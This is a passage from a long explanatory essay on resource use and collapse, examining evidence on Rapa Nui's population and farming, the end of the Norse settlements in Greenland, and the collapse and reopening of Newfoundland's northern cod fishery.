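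DiNapoli and colleagues overstated their results when they wrote that their conclusions "falsify" claims of an earlier decline. One of their four models, a logistic model with a fixed limit, cannot produce a crash from a small founding population, whatever the data, so only the other three could have shown one. In those three, the estimated effects of palms and climate were close to zero, with wide margins of error. The researchers acknowledge that the sample may be too small to tell the four models apart. The dates can be explained without a crash, which undermines the case that Lima and colleagues made for one, but they do not rule out a modest decline.

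### A long drought

The climate did become drier. Stein and colleagues measured hydrogen in the waxy coating of ancient leaves from two mud cores, from Rano Aroi and Rano Kao. Hydrogen has a light and a heavy form, and rain on Rapa Nui contains less of the heavy form in wet years. Plants make their wax using hydrogen from the water they take up, so the wax in each layer of mud records the rainfall of its time.

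In both cores the share of heavy hydrogen jumped in the mid-1500s. Stein and colleagues calculated that annual rainfall in the 170 years before European contact was about 750 millimetres lower at one site, and 620 lower at the other, than between 1200 and 1550. The island now gets about 1,100 millimetres a year. In a drought between 2010 and 2017, which dried out the lake beside the main statue quarry, the shortfall was about 370 millimetres.

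The exact rainfall amounts are uncertain. The conversion from heavy hydrogen to rainfall is based on 27 years of modern records, in which yearly rainfall explains only about a quarter of the variation in heavy hydrogen. At Rano Kao, evaporation from the lake would also have raised the share of heavy hydrogen, making the drought look worse than it was. But two sites with different water sources show the same change at the same time, which makes a long dry period hard to doubt.

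The timing of the drought weakens the link that Lima and colleagues drew between climate and population. The first population decline they identified began around 1430 and was nearly over by the sharpest drying, between 1500 and 1560. The second decline does fall within the dry period.

Rapanui society also changed in these years. The Rapanui had built platforms fastest between about 1350 and 1450, and building slowed from about 1550. The centre of religious life moved from the statue quarry to Rano Kao, which held water reliably, and men began to win power through an athletic contest instead of inheriting it. Stein and colleagues consider it plausible that a water shortage caused some of these changes, but archaeologists cannot date them precisely enough to be sure.

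On St. Matthew, the snow probably killed more reindeer because they had already eaten the lichen. The loss of the forest may likewise have made the drought on Rapa Nui more harmful, because bare soil dries and erodes faster than shaded soil. In an interview in Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025), the lead author, Redmond Stein, said that the study did not make deforestation unimportant and that it was still unclear how less rain had made life harder. Stein also saw no strong evidence that the population had collapsed. If the two pressures did combine, the Rapanui survived them, unlike the reindeer.

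### How many people the gardens could feed

The Rapanui grew much of their food in rock gardens, by spreading stones over the soil or mixing broken rock into it. If archaeologists knew how much land these gardens covered, they could estimate how many people the island had fed and judge whether a population of 15,000 was possible. An earlier satellite survey had put the area at about 4 to 21 square kilometres, but it had often misclassified roads and lava flows as gardens.

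In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) used newer images that record short-wave infrared light, which is sensitive to moisture and minerals. They trained computer models on gardens and other ground that they had identified on foot in 2019 and 2023. The best model classified about 82 percent of its test samples correctly. After the team removed obvious errors by hand, 0.76 square kilometres of gardens remained, less than half a percent of the island. They calculated that these gardens could have fed at most 3,901 people on sweet potatoes, with an average of about 2,000 across six farming scenarios. They added 50 percent to that average for seafood and other crops, which gave about 3,000, the number early visitors had reported.

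The paper's arithmetic appears to contain a tenfold error. An area of 0.76 square kilometres is 76 hectares, but the population table uses 760. The table multiplies 760 hectares by a yield of 5.09 tonnes per hectare and by 2,809 kilocalories a day per tonne, then divides by the 2,785 kilocalories a person needs a day. The result is 3,901 people, but using 76 hectares would give 390.

| Farming pattern | Soil nitrogen | People fed, published table (760 ha) | People fed by 76 ha |
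|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | low | 1,119 | 112 |
| Continuous | high | 3,901 | 390 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | low | 912 | 91 |
| 5 years on, 5 off | high | 3,066 | 307 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | low | 716 | 72 |
| 3 years on, 15 off | high | 2,248 | 225 |

The mistake is almost certainly in the table, not the mapped area. The paper describes its total as roughly a fifth of the lowest earlier estimate, which fits 0.76 square kilometres, not 7.6. Archaeology's *How Many People Lived on Rapa Nui?* likewise gives 185 acres, or 75 hectares, alongside the figure of 3,900 people. The journal does not appear to have issued a correction.

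The comparison with older work has a second problem. For the earlier estimate of about 16,000 people, the table lists 3,134 hectares of rock gardens, which is one and a half times the earlier survey's own maximum and 19 percent of the island. According to Science News' *A new study challenges the idea that Rapa Nui islanders caused an 'ecocide'*, an earlier study had judged about 19 percent of the island suitable for growing sweet potatoes. The table therefore seems to compare all the land people could have farmed with the land where a satellite can still detect gardens.

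With the area corrected and other food allowed for, the method yields about 300 people. Nobody believes so few lived on Rapa Nui, since visitors in the 1700s reported at least five times as many. Either the survey missed most of the gardens or most of the crops grew elsewhere. In both cases, the survey cannot set an upper limit on the population, and its estimate no longer agrees with the early visitors' figures.

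The correction also strengthens the objections that other archaeologists raised when the paper came out. Christopher Stevenson, a co-author of the two earlier studies, told Science News that the training data came from near the coast and that the models had missed known gardens on the middle slopes of the largest volcano. Van Tilburg and her colleague Sarah Sherwood had found signs of crops in very fertile soil at an inland quarry, where farmers needed no rocks. They pointed out that nobody knows which gardens were in use at the same time. Davis and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that modern building and ploughing have disturbed about 25 square kilometres and may have destroyed some gardens.

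This means the case against a crash rests mainly on the genomes, with some support from the radiocarbon dates and the platforms, but it does not make the figure of 15,000 credible again. Together, the three kinds of evidence make a population fall as large as the one in the popular story very unlikely. The island's peak population is still unknown.

### A lost forest and a new way to farm

The palm is extinct. A few trees may have survived into the 1800s, when sheep would have eaten any seedlings. But the Rapanui fed themselves from the cleared land for centuries after the forest began to thin, in large part because of their rock gardens.

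The soils of Rapa Nui are old, and rain has washed out much of their nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. Burning palms released a short burst of nutrients, which helped for a few harvests. Stones gave a smaller but lasting benefit. They broke up the wind, shaded the ground, slowed evaporation, and kept the soil cooler by day and warmer at night. Freshly broken rock also released minerals as it weathered. Lima and colleagues date the first stone gardens to after 1300, when much of the forest was still standing, so stone gardening spread while the forest was declining.

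Lipo goes further, saying that the islanders never needed the palms. Their food came from cleared land, and according to Binghamton University, the palms could not supply timber for canoes or houses. The journalist Michael Marshall, in *What really happened on Easter Island?* (2026), adds that the island had no large hardwoods when the settlers arrived, so they may have been more isolated than they had expected. This would undercut Diamond's argument that the loss of the palms led to the loss of canoes. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, however, attribute the end of long voyages to a shortage of wood. The 15 genomes contain about 10 percent Native American ancestry, from contact between roughly 1250 and 1430. This shows that Polynesians and South Americans met around the time of settlement or soon after, but not who sailed or which island the canoes came from.

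Lipo's claim may understate the harm of clearing the forest, even if the palms were useless as timber. A forest also holds soil in place and circulates water and nutrients. Lima and colleagues cite evidence of widespread erosion between 1200 and 1650. DiNapoli and colleagues cite work that found no catastrophic erosion, and they argue that the loss of the palms opened land for crops. On either view, farmers had to use stones to do some of what the trees had done.

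Dylan Davis, who led the garden survey, told Columbia University's climate news site, State of the Planet, that the lesson is the opposite of the collapse theory, because people coped with scarce resources by modifying their environment. His survey is poor evidence for a particular population size, but the gardens support his point.

Whether this counts against the dependence argument depends on what the Rapanui relied on. If they relied on the palms, they destroyed a resource they needed, although the rats and the trees' slow growth kept them from seeing it in time. The evidence fits better if they relied on soil that could grow food. They put great labour into that soil and also managed fresh water carefully, carving basins to catch rain and building cisterns along the coast. On this reading, the argument holds for the Rapanui themselves, because they maintained the soil and water they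 needed to survive.

It did not protect the palms, though. An agent needs a resource only until something else can do the same job. Each new rock garden made the remaining trees a little less necessary, so the reason to save them weakened as they became rarer. Replacing trees with rock gardens worked because the island had plenty of stone and the change took centuries. It was also permanent, so later generations could not bring the forest back. The Rapanui still live on their island, whereas the Norse farms in Greenland, another of Diamond's examples, ended up empty.

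## The Norse settlements in Greenland

Around 985, farmers from Iceland settled the fjords of southwest Greenland in two clusters. The Eastern Settlement lay near the southern tip, and the smaller Western Settlement, which never had more than about 800 people, lay farther up the coast. *Disequilibrium, Adaptation, and the Norse Settlement of Greenland* (Jackson, Arneborg and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate of 1,400 to 2,200 for their combined peak population, around 1300. The settlers kept cattle, sheep and goats, and cut hay each summer to feed them through the winter. In spring they hunted migrating seals. In summer some of them sailed about 800 kilometres north to kill walruses, whose tusks they traded to Europe for iron and other goods. The Western Settlement ended in the late 1300s and the Eastern Settlement around 1450.

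In *Collapse*, Diamond argued that the Norse damaged their land and then refused to change. In his account, they cleared the scrub, cut turf for their houses and let their animals overgraze, so the soil eroded and the land yielded less hay. They kept cattle for prestige, would not eat fish, and learned nothing from the Inuit, who were moving into Greenland from Arctic Canada and knew how to live there.

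### The pastures

Later work gives little support to the claim about the land. Jackson and colleagues agree that Norse farming sped up erosion but report that the damage was far more isolated than many accounts suggest and had little effect on the hayfields beside the farms.

The same kind of farmers did much more damage in Iceland than in Greenland. Dugmore, McGovern and colleagues note in *Cultural adaptation, compounding vulnerabilities and conjunctures in Norse Greenland* (2012) that Iceland has probably lost some 20,000 square kilometres of soil cover since people arrived. Yet Icelanders never abandoned the island, and their livestock numbers peaked in modern times, when the accumulated soil loss was also greatest. Eroded pasture alone is therefore a poor explanation for the empty farms in Greenland.

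### From cattle to seals

The claim that the Norse would not adapt can be tested on their skeletons. Seafood contains more of a heavy form of carbon, carbon-13, than food from Greenland's land does, and the protein in bone records what a person ate over roughly the last 5 to 20 years of life. Arneborg, Lynnerup and Heinemeier (2012), in *Human Diet and Subsistence Patterns in Norse Greenland AD c.980–AD c.1450*, used a scale on which a diet with no seafood gives a value of −19.2 and one whose protein all comes from the sea gives −13.4. For a person with a value of δ, this means:

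marine share of protein = (δ + 19.2) / 5.8

A young woman buried at Sandnes in the Western Settlement in the late 1300s had a value of −14.1, so about 88 percent of her protein came from the sea. Arneborg and colleagues put the marine share at 15 to 50 percent for the first generations and 50 to 80 percent for the last. For their dated skeletons, the formula gives an average of about 21 percent for the 16 people who died before 1200 and 61 percent for the 23 who died after 1300.

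More than half of the early skeletons come from a single churchyard, and some of those people may have grown up in Iceland, where most people ate less seafood. Leaving out that churchyard raises the early average only to 24 percent, so immigration does not explain the change.

Most of the added food was probably seal, since seal bones also became more common in the farms' rubbish heaps. Fish bones are very rare at every period, as Diamond had stressed. Dugmore and colleagues argue that sealing was more practical than fishing, because harp and hooded seals arrived in spring, when stored food was running low, while sea ice made winter fishing, which Icelanders relied on, much harder in Greenland.

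The Norse adapted on a large scale. But Diamond was right that they never took up the Inuit method of hunting ringed seals through the winter ice. They also kept farming. Arneborg and colleagues found no change in how the Norse fed their animals, although many farms replaced cattle with hardier sheep and goats.

### How specialisation became a trap

Dugmore and colleagues argue that turning to seals got the Norse through the hard years of the 1200s and 1300s but left them more vulnerable to what came next. They call the result a rigidity trap.

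The Norse settlers' reliance on migrating seals began as a sensible choice. In a computer model of Norse farming, livestock alone could not feed a household under any realistic assumptions, and a farmer who slaughtered much of a herd in a cold year needed three to five years to rebuild it. Hunters could not take many more caribou or local harbour seals without wiping them out. According to a Norwegian priest, they needed the bishop's permission to hunt caribou on one island. Migrating seals were so numerous that the Norse could hardly reduce their numbers, so extra labour spent hunting them reliably brought in more food.

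The spring hunt was a group effort that probably took most of the boats and able crews. Years of practice improved the crews' skills and the arrangements for sharing the work and the meat, but did not teach them to hunt through ice, which took complex gear and very different skills. The Norse would probably have had to learn those skills from the Inuit. The two groups exchanged some objects, but they also fought. ScienceNordic's *Greenland's Viking settlers feasted on seals, then left* quotes the view that the two peoples were too different for the Norse to become Inuit, even as their diets grew more alike.

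The old way of life became harder to leave, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a household needs 90 units of food a year and gets 100 from its farm and the seal hunt. Hunting through the ice would bring in 60 units for a beginner and 120 for someone with ten years' practice. Switching would eventually provide more food, but the household would starve in the first winter. If it had started when the old way still yielded 150, it could have spared the labour to learn but would have seen little reason to.

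Moving to the inner fjords made the problem worse. As the climate deteriorated, families left farms on the outer coast and in the uplands for the inner fjords, where the hay was better. According to Jackson and colleagues, this made it easier to share labour but put people farther from the seals. Crews had to haul more meat farther, through drifting ice and, especially after 1425, more frequent storms. With so many of the hunters in boats at the same time, one accident could hurt every farm. Icelandic annals report that in 1379 attackers, probably Inuit, killed 18 Greenlanders and captured two boys. Dugmore and colleagues estimate that the Norse could have lost as much as 5 percent of their active hunters in this raid.

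Jackson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2012 paper, put more of the blame on farming itself. In their view, the Norse kept adjusting their hunting, herds and buildings so they could continue farming, which limited how well they could hunt. This is closer to Diamond's view than their rejection of his erosion claim suggests.

The Norse seem to have left the seals and most of their pasture in usable condition, as the dependence argument would predict. They still became fragile because they relied more and more on one of their resources. The skeletons are good evidence of that growing reliance. The evidence that it ended the settlements is much weaker, since Dugmore and colleagues infer the danger from how the hunt worked and have no physical evidence of a lost fleet or a failed season.

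### Walrus ivory

The best evidence that the Norse depleted a resource concerns walruses, which they hunted mainly for export. Walruses lived around Iceland when the first settlers arrived but later disappeared, probably because of hunting. Some of the people who moved on to Greenland may have been looking for more ivory, much as the logging companies Diamond describes move on to the next forest.

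*Greenland Norse walrus exploitation deep into the Arctic* (Ruiz-Puerta, Jarrett and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same pattern within Greenland. Traders shipped tusks still attached to the front of the skull, and European workshops threw away the bone. The team compared DNA from 31 pieces, mostly this discarded bone, with DNA from 100 walruses of known origin. Only two of the 11 pieces from before about 1120 came from the North Water, an area of open sea between northwest Greenland and Canada, compared with 14 of the 20 later pieces.

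A voyage to the North Water took about 30 days out and 15 back, which left two to four weeks for hunting before the autumn storms. Only the larger ships could make the trip, and a crew that came home late missed the hay harvest. Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues suggest that the Norse had exhausted one accessible walrus stock after another.

The origin of the ivory cannot prove this by itself. Rising demand could also have drawn hunters north, and some of the tusks may have come from trade with the Inuit. The Norse were still taking some walruses near their settlements after 1120, so the local stock had not disappeared.

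The size and sex of the animals killed make it more likely that hunting depleted the walruses. The archaeologist James Barrett and colleagues found in *Ecological globalisation, serial depletion and the medieval trade of walrus rostra* (2020) that the latest medieval skull pieces came from smaller walruses, many of them female, and from a genetic group most common in northern Greenland. Hunters who want ivory would normally choose large males with big tusks, so a shift to smaller animals suggests that large ones had become harder to find. The shift could also reflect which walruses gathered at the northern sites.

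Barrett and colleagues also considered what happened when elephant ivory became more common in Europe and walrus ivory lost value. A falling price usually discourages hunting, because people find better-paid work. The Greenlanders had little else to sell. If they needed a fixed amount of iron, timber and church goods, then:

tusks needed = cost of imports / price per tusk

A settlement whose imports cost 1,000 units has to sell 100 tusks at a price of 10, but 200 at a price of 5. Lower prices would therefore speed up the depletion of walrus, which would make each tusk harder to get. Hunters might see this happening and still be unable to stop, since they had no control over European prices and no other export.

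Whether hunting increased in this way is uncertain. Ruiz-Puerta and colleagues place the peak of ivory exports around 1250 and think that northern voyages were occasional, especially once the weather and sea ice worsened. They estimate that a handful of ships sailing every few years could have supplied all the ivory recorded in written sources. The evidence for depletion is strong in Iceland but only suggestive in Greenland, and nobody has shown that the North Water stock was close to running out.

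### Climate, trade and emigration

Cold was long the usual explanation for the end of the settlements. Zhao, Castañeda and colleagues argued in *Prolonged drying trend coincident with the demise of Norse settlement* (2022) that drought mattered more. Mud from a lake beside a former Norse farm showed only minor changes in temperature but a long drying trend, which would have reduced the hay harvest. More recently, a dry year in 2008 halved the harvest in southern Greenland, according to TheScienceBreaker's *Drought may have prompted the Vikings departure from Greenland*. But a critic quoted in Live Science's *Drought helped push the Vikings out of Greenland, new study finds* objected that the 2022 study had not shown that the medieval drying was severe enough to reduce plant growth significantly.

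A newer record supports the drying trend. Faust, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent influence of the North Atlantic Oscillation on Late Holocene hydroclimate*, measured niobium in mud from a fjord in the Eastern Settlement area. A local river washes this metal out of unusual rocks, so less niobium means less rain and meltwater. The amount fell from about the year 1000. The team's explanation fits the small temperature changes at the lake too, because the winds that bring dry weather to this coast also tend to bring milder weather. However, the worst of the drying came after the Norse had gone. The lake record was driest in the 1500s, and niobium reached its lowest level around 1700.

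Farmers were also losing land to the sea. Borreggine and colleagues (2023), in *Sea-level rise in Southwest Greenland as a contributor to Viking abandonment*, modelled the effect of the growing ice sheet, whose weight pressed down the land and whose gravity pulled seawater towards the coast. Together with a longer regional trend, these effects raised the local sea level by about 3 metres and flooded 204 square kilometres. The university news article *Did rising seas drive Vikings out of Greenland?* (Harvard Gazette, 2023) reported that the sea "likely played a major role". The paper's abstract more cautiously proposes that flooding may have acted together with other pressures.

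None of this explains why people stayed in Iceland, which also had hard years. Iceland had 10 to 15 times as many inhabitants, and it could sell dried fish and wool to the English and German merchants who came to dominate the North Atlantic trade. Greenland had only luxuries to sell. Regular ships from Norway stopped after the 1370s, and the last known voyage was around 1420. Dugmore, Keller and McGovern, in *Norse Greenland Settlement* (2007), argued that this change in trade, more than the climate, could have doomed the settlements. The Norse could feed themselves without Europe, but they ran short of iron, made some axe heads from whalebone and had no timber to build ocean-going ships.

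Some of the Norse probably left. The last written record of them in Greenland concerns a wedding in 1408, and the couple later lived in Iceland. Even slow emigration could have emptied the settlements, because a community of 2,000 that loses 20 more people a year than it gains is gone within a century. Genetic studies of today's Greenlanders have found no sign that the Norse merged with the Inuit, so the last Norse either died in Greenland or sailed away. Archaeologists do not yet know how many did each.

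The trap helps explain why a small community had so few options by 1400, but it cannot explain the settlements' end without the loss of trade and worsening conditions at sea. The loss of trade is the strongest candidate for the decisive cause because it most clearly distinguishes Greenland from Iceland, although Greenland's tiny population is hard to rule out. Depleted walrus herds may have hastened the loss of trade, but European merchants had turned to fish and would have had little use for Greenland's ivory even if walruses had been plentiful.

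## The northern cod of Newfoundland

Canada was an unusually capable manager of the northern cod, which live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. From 1977, it had exclusive fishing rights over nearly all of their range. Its fisheries department employed scientists who assessed the stock every year, and it had a cautious official target for the catch. The stock still collapsed, falling in the early 1990s to the lowest level on record.

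*Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) reports that people had fished northern cod for about five hundred years without ruining the stock. Then European factory trawlers arrived, and the yearly catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968 before falling sharply. On 1 January 1977, Canada claimed a 200-nautical-mile fishing zone, which shut out most foreign boats. The government then subsidised a Canadian trawler fleet and, between 1978 and 1984, almost doubled the quota from 135,000 to 266,000 tonnes.

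The official target was a fishing rate called F0.1. Each extra hour of fishing adds less to the total catch from a generation of fish than the hour before it, and F0.1 is the rate at which an extra hour adds only a tenth as much as the first hour on an unfished stock. For northern cod, this meant catching somewhat under a fifth of the fishable stock each year, less than the rate that would have yielded the most weight from each generation.

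In the spring of 1987, the department's scientists calculated that this target allowed a catch of 293,000 tonnes for 1988, and the government set the quota lower, at 266,000. By the autumn of 1988, it was apparent that earlier assessments had overestimated the stock (Baird, Bishop and Murphy 1990). The new estimate implied a target catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the government set the quota at 235,000, then at about 200,000 for 1990 and 190,000 for 1991.

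Canada's fisheries department closed the commercial northern cod fishery in July 1992. About 30,000 people lost their jobs, which *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) describes as the largest layoff in Canadian history. The department expected the closure to last two years, but it lasted 32.

### How the estimates went wrong

Nobody can count the cod in an open sea, so the scientists estimated their number from two main sources. A research ship towed a net at many positions across the fishing grounds each autumn, and commercial trawlers reported how much they caught per hour. The second source is useful only under an assumption:

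catch per hour = q × S

The catch rate, or catch per hour of fishing, equals qS, where S is the size of the stock and q, which fisheries scientists call catchability, is the share of the stock that an hour of fishing takes. If q never changes, a halved catch rate means a halved stock. But if q rises while the stock shrinks, the catch rate can stay level or go up.

Cod gather in dense shoals, so catches are likely to stay high even as the stock shrinks. Hutchings (1996), in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, sorted the research ship's tows by the weight of fish in the net. Between 1981 and 1992, the share of tows that caught less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent, and the share that caught between 100 and 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. The share that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until 1992, when it dropped to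 zero. Hutchings attributed this pattern to a small, constant number of dense shoals that kept drawing in fish from surrounding waters where cod were sparser. A trawler crew that could find those shoals would have noticed little change.

Trawlers also became more powerful and better at finding fish. An example with invented numbers combines the two effects. The shoals are as dense as ever, but the fish now occupy half their former area, and better sonar has cut the time that skippers spend searching:

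| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Real stock (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Catch per hour of towing through a shoal (tonnes) | 4 | 4 |
| Minutes of towing in each hour at sea | 30 | 40 |
| Catch per hour at sea (tonnes) | 2 | 2.67 |
| Stock inferred from the catch rate (tonnes) | 1,000,000 | 1,333,000 |
| Quota set at a fifth of the inferred stock (tonnes) | 200,000 | 267,000 |
| Share of the real stock that the quota takes | 20% | 53% |

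The stock has halved while the catch rate has risen by a third, so a manager who means to take a fifth of the fish is taking more than half.

Random tows over the original area would reveal the loss in this example, because half of them would now come up empty. Real surveys are less clear, since a few big hauls account for much of the total catch. If 1.5 percent of tows hit a dense shoal, a survey of 200 tows would hit one three times on average, but by chance nearly two surveys in five would do so at most once or at least five times. A scientist who saw a poor survey one year and good commercial catches the next had some excuse for trusting the catches.

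There were warnings, though. *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance* (Murphy and Shelton, 1997) describes a 1986 working paper in which a scientist named Winters argued that the commercial catch rates were pushing the estimates too high. Catch rates were also falling for inshore fishermen, whose traps and gillnets stay in one place and cannot follow a shoal. Over the twelve years before the closure, their catch rates fell by 40 percent in traps and 75 percent in gillnets, according to fishermen's reports collected by Hutchings and Ferguson (2000) in *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*. These figures depend on memory, and cod may stay away from the coast for reasons unrelated to their total number. But the inshore trend was the opposite of the offshore one, and the inshore boats were using more gear and finer mesh.

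Researchers dispute how much reliance on commercial catch rates contributed to the collapse. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, recalculated the stock's past size using only the research ship's data. Shelton agreed that the commercial data had made the estimates too high in some years, but found no evidence that assuming a constant q was a significant factor in the collapse. So the mechanism in the example is real, but correcting for it might not have prevented the collapse.

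Researchers also disagree about when the decline began. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that the weight of spawning fish fell from the early 1960s to the late 1970s, recovered through the 1980s and dropped steeply only in the early 1990s. An older account, U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, likewise attributes the belief in a late-1980s collapse to a large drop in the estimates between 1987 and 1989, which the public mistook for a drop in the stock. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the gradual thinning that Hutchings found in the survey tows from 1981. If the newer history is right, the catch rates of the 1980s exaggerated a real recovery more than they hid a decline. Under either history, the quotas were far too large for the stock.

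### The gap between advice and quotas

The scientists corrected their mistake more than three years before the closure, but the government still set the 1989 quota at almost twice what the target allowed.

The rationale for the quota was that, by the department's calculations, a catch of 235,000 tonnes would keep the stock about the same size over the year. The target catch would have let it grow. The quota left no room for error, even though the scientists had just found an error of more than half.

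That error also gave a minister reason to wonder whether the department would revise its advice again. It had put the target catch for 1988 at 293,000 tonnes and was now asking for 125,000 for 1989. Cutting the quota by half would certainly close fish plants in towns with few other employers, while the benefit would come years later, and only if the new estimate was right. Even in 1991, when the quota was the lowest in a decade, the fishery supported some 31,000 jobs directly or indirectly, nine tenths in Newfoundland and Labrador.

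Catching too few fish is usually easier to correct than catching too many, so a compromise between the two numbers may be less prudent than it looks. If the stock is larger than the scientists fear, boats can catch most of the fish they left behind the next year. If it is smaller, the extra catch comes out of the breeding stock, and the next cut has to be deeper. Fishing towns can't always wait a year, however, because a plant that closes for lack of fish may never reopen.

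A former union employee recalls in Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod’s Past Also Be Its Future* (2019) that the first sign of trouble appeared in the 1987–88 survey and assessment. It might have been an outlier, and nobody changed the quota. By the winter of 1989, the writer recalls, the stock was clearly in serious decline. The government had meanwhile appointed an independent Northern Cod Review Panel. In early 1990 the panel recommended an immediate cut in the fishing rate, but the quotas came down in steps.

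The quotas for northern cod from 1989 to 1991 added up to about 625,000 tonnes. Holding the quota at 125,000 tonnes a year would have allowed a total catch of 375,000 tonnes, about 250,000 less. That difference is nearly half the weight of all the spawning northern cod alive in 2026. If boats had left those 250,000 tonnes of cod in the water, the fish's survival would have depended on what else was killing cod.

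### Overfishing, cold water and capelin

In 1994 Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued that overfishing explained the collapse, and in a 1996 review Hutchings called it the "sole significant cause". The main alternative explanation was the Labrador Current, which was unusually cold in those years. According to Hamilton and Haedrich (1999), some people hoped that nature was to blame, but the cold was patchy and left vast areas still suitable for cod. Hamilton and Haedrich agreed that overfishing alone was the best explanation, and added that cold water may have crowded the fish together and made them easier to catch.

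If a harsh environment had killed young cod, unusually few would have reached spawning age before the collapse. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse*, compared those generations with earlier ones in six Canadian populations and found no difference in how many reached that age. They calculated that their test would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20 percent. Their review of 20 North Atlantic stocks, *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, found that fishing mortality had been very high in the years before each stock reached its low point. Other analysts found poor generations in the 1980s, and slower growth, in several Canadian stocks at once. That pattern suggests a shared environmental cause, although the same government also set fishing policy for all of those stocks.

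The possibility that adult cod were dying of something other than fishing is harder to rule out. The department's biologists concluded this after the closure because so many fish were missing from the surveys. Myers and Cadigan (1994) objected in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse* that the biologists had treated the survey's errors as independent. A survey that misses a shoal misses fish of several ages together, so many fish can appear to have died when the survey only failed to find them. Myers and Cadigan built a model that allowed for such errors and found little support for the biologists' conclusion.

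The department's current model nevertheless gives natural deaths a large role. Biologists express natural mortality as a rate, M, where e^(−M) is the share of fish that would survive a year without fishing. Before the cod collapse, M was below 0.4, so at least two thirds would have survived. The department estimates that M peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94, when only about 8 percent would survive. The likely cause is hunger, since capelin, the small fish that northern cod mainly eat, collapsed in 1991 and have never returned to their former numbers.

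The timing gives this explanation some support, because cod went on disappearing from the offshore surveys after commercial fishing stopped in July 1992. But unreported catches can look like natural deaths in the statistics. Hutchings and Ferguson estimated that unreported inshore catches may have tripled during the 1980s. The department's model allows for incomplete reporting, but nobody knows exactly how incomplete it was. Some of the missing fish may also have moved inshore, where the research ship did not go and where catch rates later in the 1990s were surprisingly good.

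Researchers also disagree about whether the cod moved. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod*, argued that cod had shifted south in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Fish caught in the south then had northern traits, including more vertebrae and a greater ability to make the antifreeze that protects their blood. Hutchings had concluded from the survey that the cod had not shifted but had dwindled in the north. The physical traits are good evidence of a real shift, because depletion in the north would not explain northern traits in fish caught in the south. Rose and colleagues did not think the shift exonerated the fleet. In their account, climate, capelin and years of fishing pushed the cod into places where boats could catch them more easily, and every index of abundance in the south rose while the whole stock fell.

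Calling fishing the "sole significant cause" now looks too strong, but the case for the environment as the sole cause is even weaker. In the department's own reconstruction, fishing killed more adult cod than everything else combined for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s. Schijns and colleagues fitted a version of the logistic equation to catches going back to 1508 and calculated that the stock could have sustained yields of about 200,000 tonnes a year if Canada had stabilised fishing in the 1980s. That figure may be too high, because their model does not include a sudden loss of capelin. In the most plausible account, as with the reindeer on St. Matthew, heavy use came before the hard conditions. Fishing had already depleted the cod when the capelin failed, and boats kept fishing through the hard few years that followed.

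The argument was partly political, because blaming the cold also excused the people who had set the quotas. In *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (2022), Hutchings, who had worked on the question after the closure, described "troubling questions about political influence" on the advice.

### The reopened fishery

The spawning stock reached its low in 1995. Most of its growth since came between 2010 and 2016, and it then stayed level until 2024. The government reopened the commercial fishery that year, after the department had adopted a new assessment method and lowered the limit below which the stock counts as critical.

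Canada sorts fish stocks into three zones by comparing the weight of spawning fish with the weight that would support the maximum sustainable yield. A stock is critical below 40 percent of the weight needed for that yield and healthy above 80 percent. The 2026 assessment estimates 542,000 tonnes of spawning cod, with a range of 423,000 to 696,000. Its figures imply thresholds of roughly 240,000 and 475,000 tonnes. The department estimates a 70 percent chance that the stock is in the healthy zone.

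However, when cod grow more slowly or die younger, the calculated best size for the stock may fall, which lowers both lines. The department's scientists acknowledge that the stock's status has tended to improve with each assessment by more than the change in biomass justifies. But the stock has also grown, with its estimated spawning weight rising by 60 percent between 2024 and 2026.

In 2025 the government raised the commercial quota from 18,000 to 38,000 tonnes, a decision that Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington site, called very controversial. In June 2026 it raised the quota again, to 59,000 tonnes. The new quota represents a total harvest rate of 12 percent, according to the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reports that the fishery workers'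 union called the increase "very sustainable".

Oceans North (2026), a conservation group, had asked the government to keep total removals, including recreational and foreign catches, at the previous season's 42,867 tonnes. A critical press release that ILR Today carried puts the new total above 65,000. The department's projections show what is at stake:

| Total removals per year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance of being in the healthy zone in 2029 |
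|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 68% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 60% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 53% |

The increase is defensible on these estimates. It adds about 8 percentage points to the risk of decline, and the harvest rate is well below that of the 1980s. But the 1988 quota was also defensible on the estimates available then, so the reliability of the estimates matters more than the size of the safety margin.

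The stock estimates have some familiar weaknesses. The department estimates the fishing rate partly by tagging cod and counting the tags that fishers send back. Catches have grown in recent years, but tag returns have not. The scientists do not know why, though fishers may be returning fewer of the tags they find. For now, the scientists have left out all tag data since 2020 because the data conflicted with the survey and made the estimates unstable. Taken at face value, the low tag returns would imply a lower fishing rate and therefore more cod, so leaving them out probably did not inflate the estimate. The research ship produced no usable autumn survey in 2021 or 2022 and an incomplete one in 2025. Nobody directly measures the catch from the recreational fishery, which the government opened to seven days a week in 2026.

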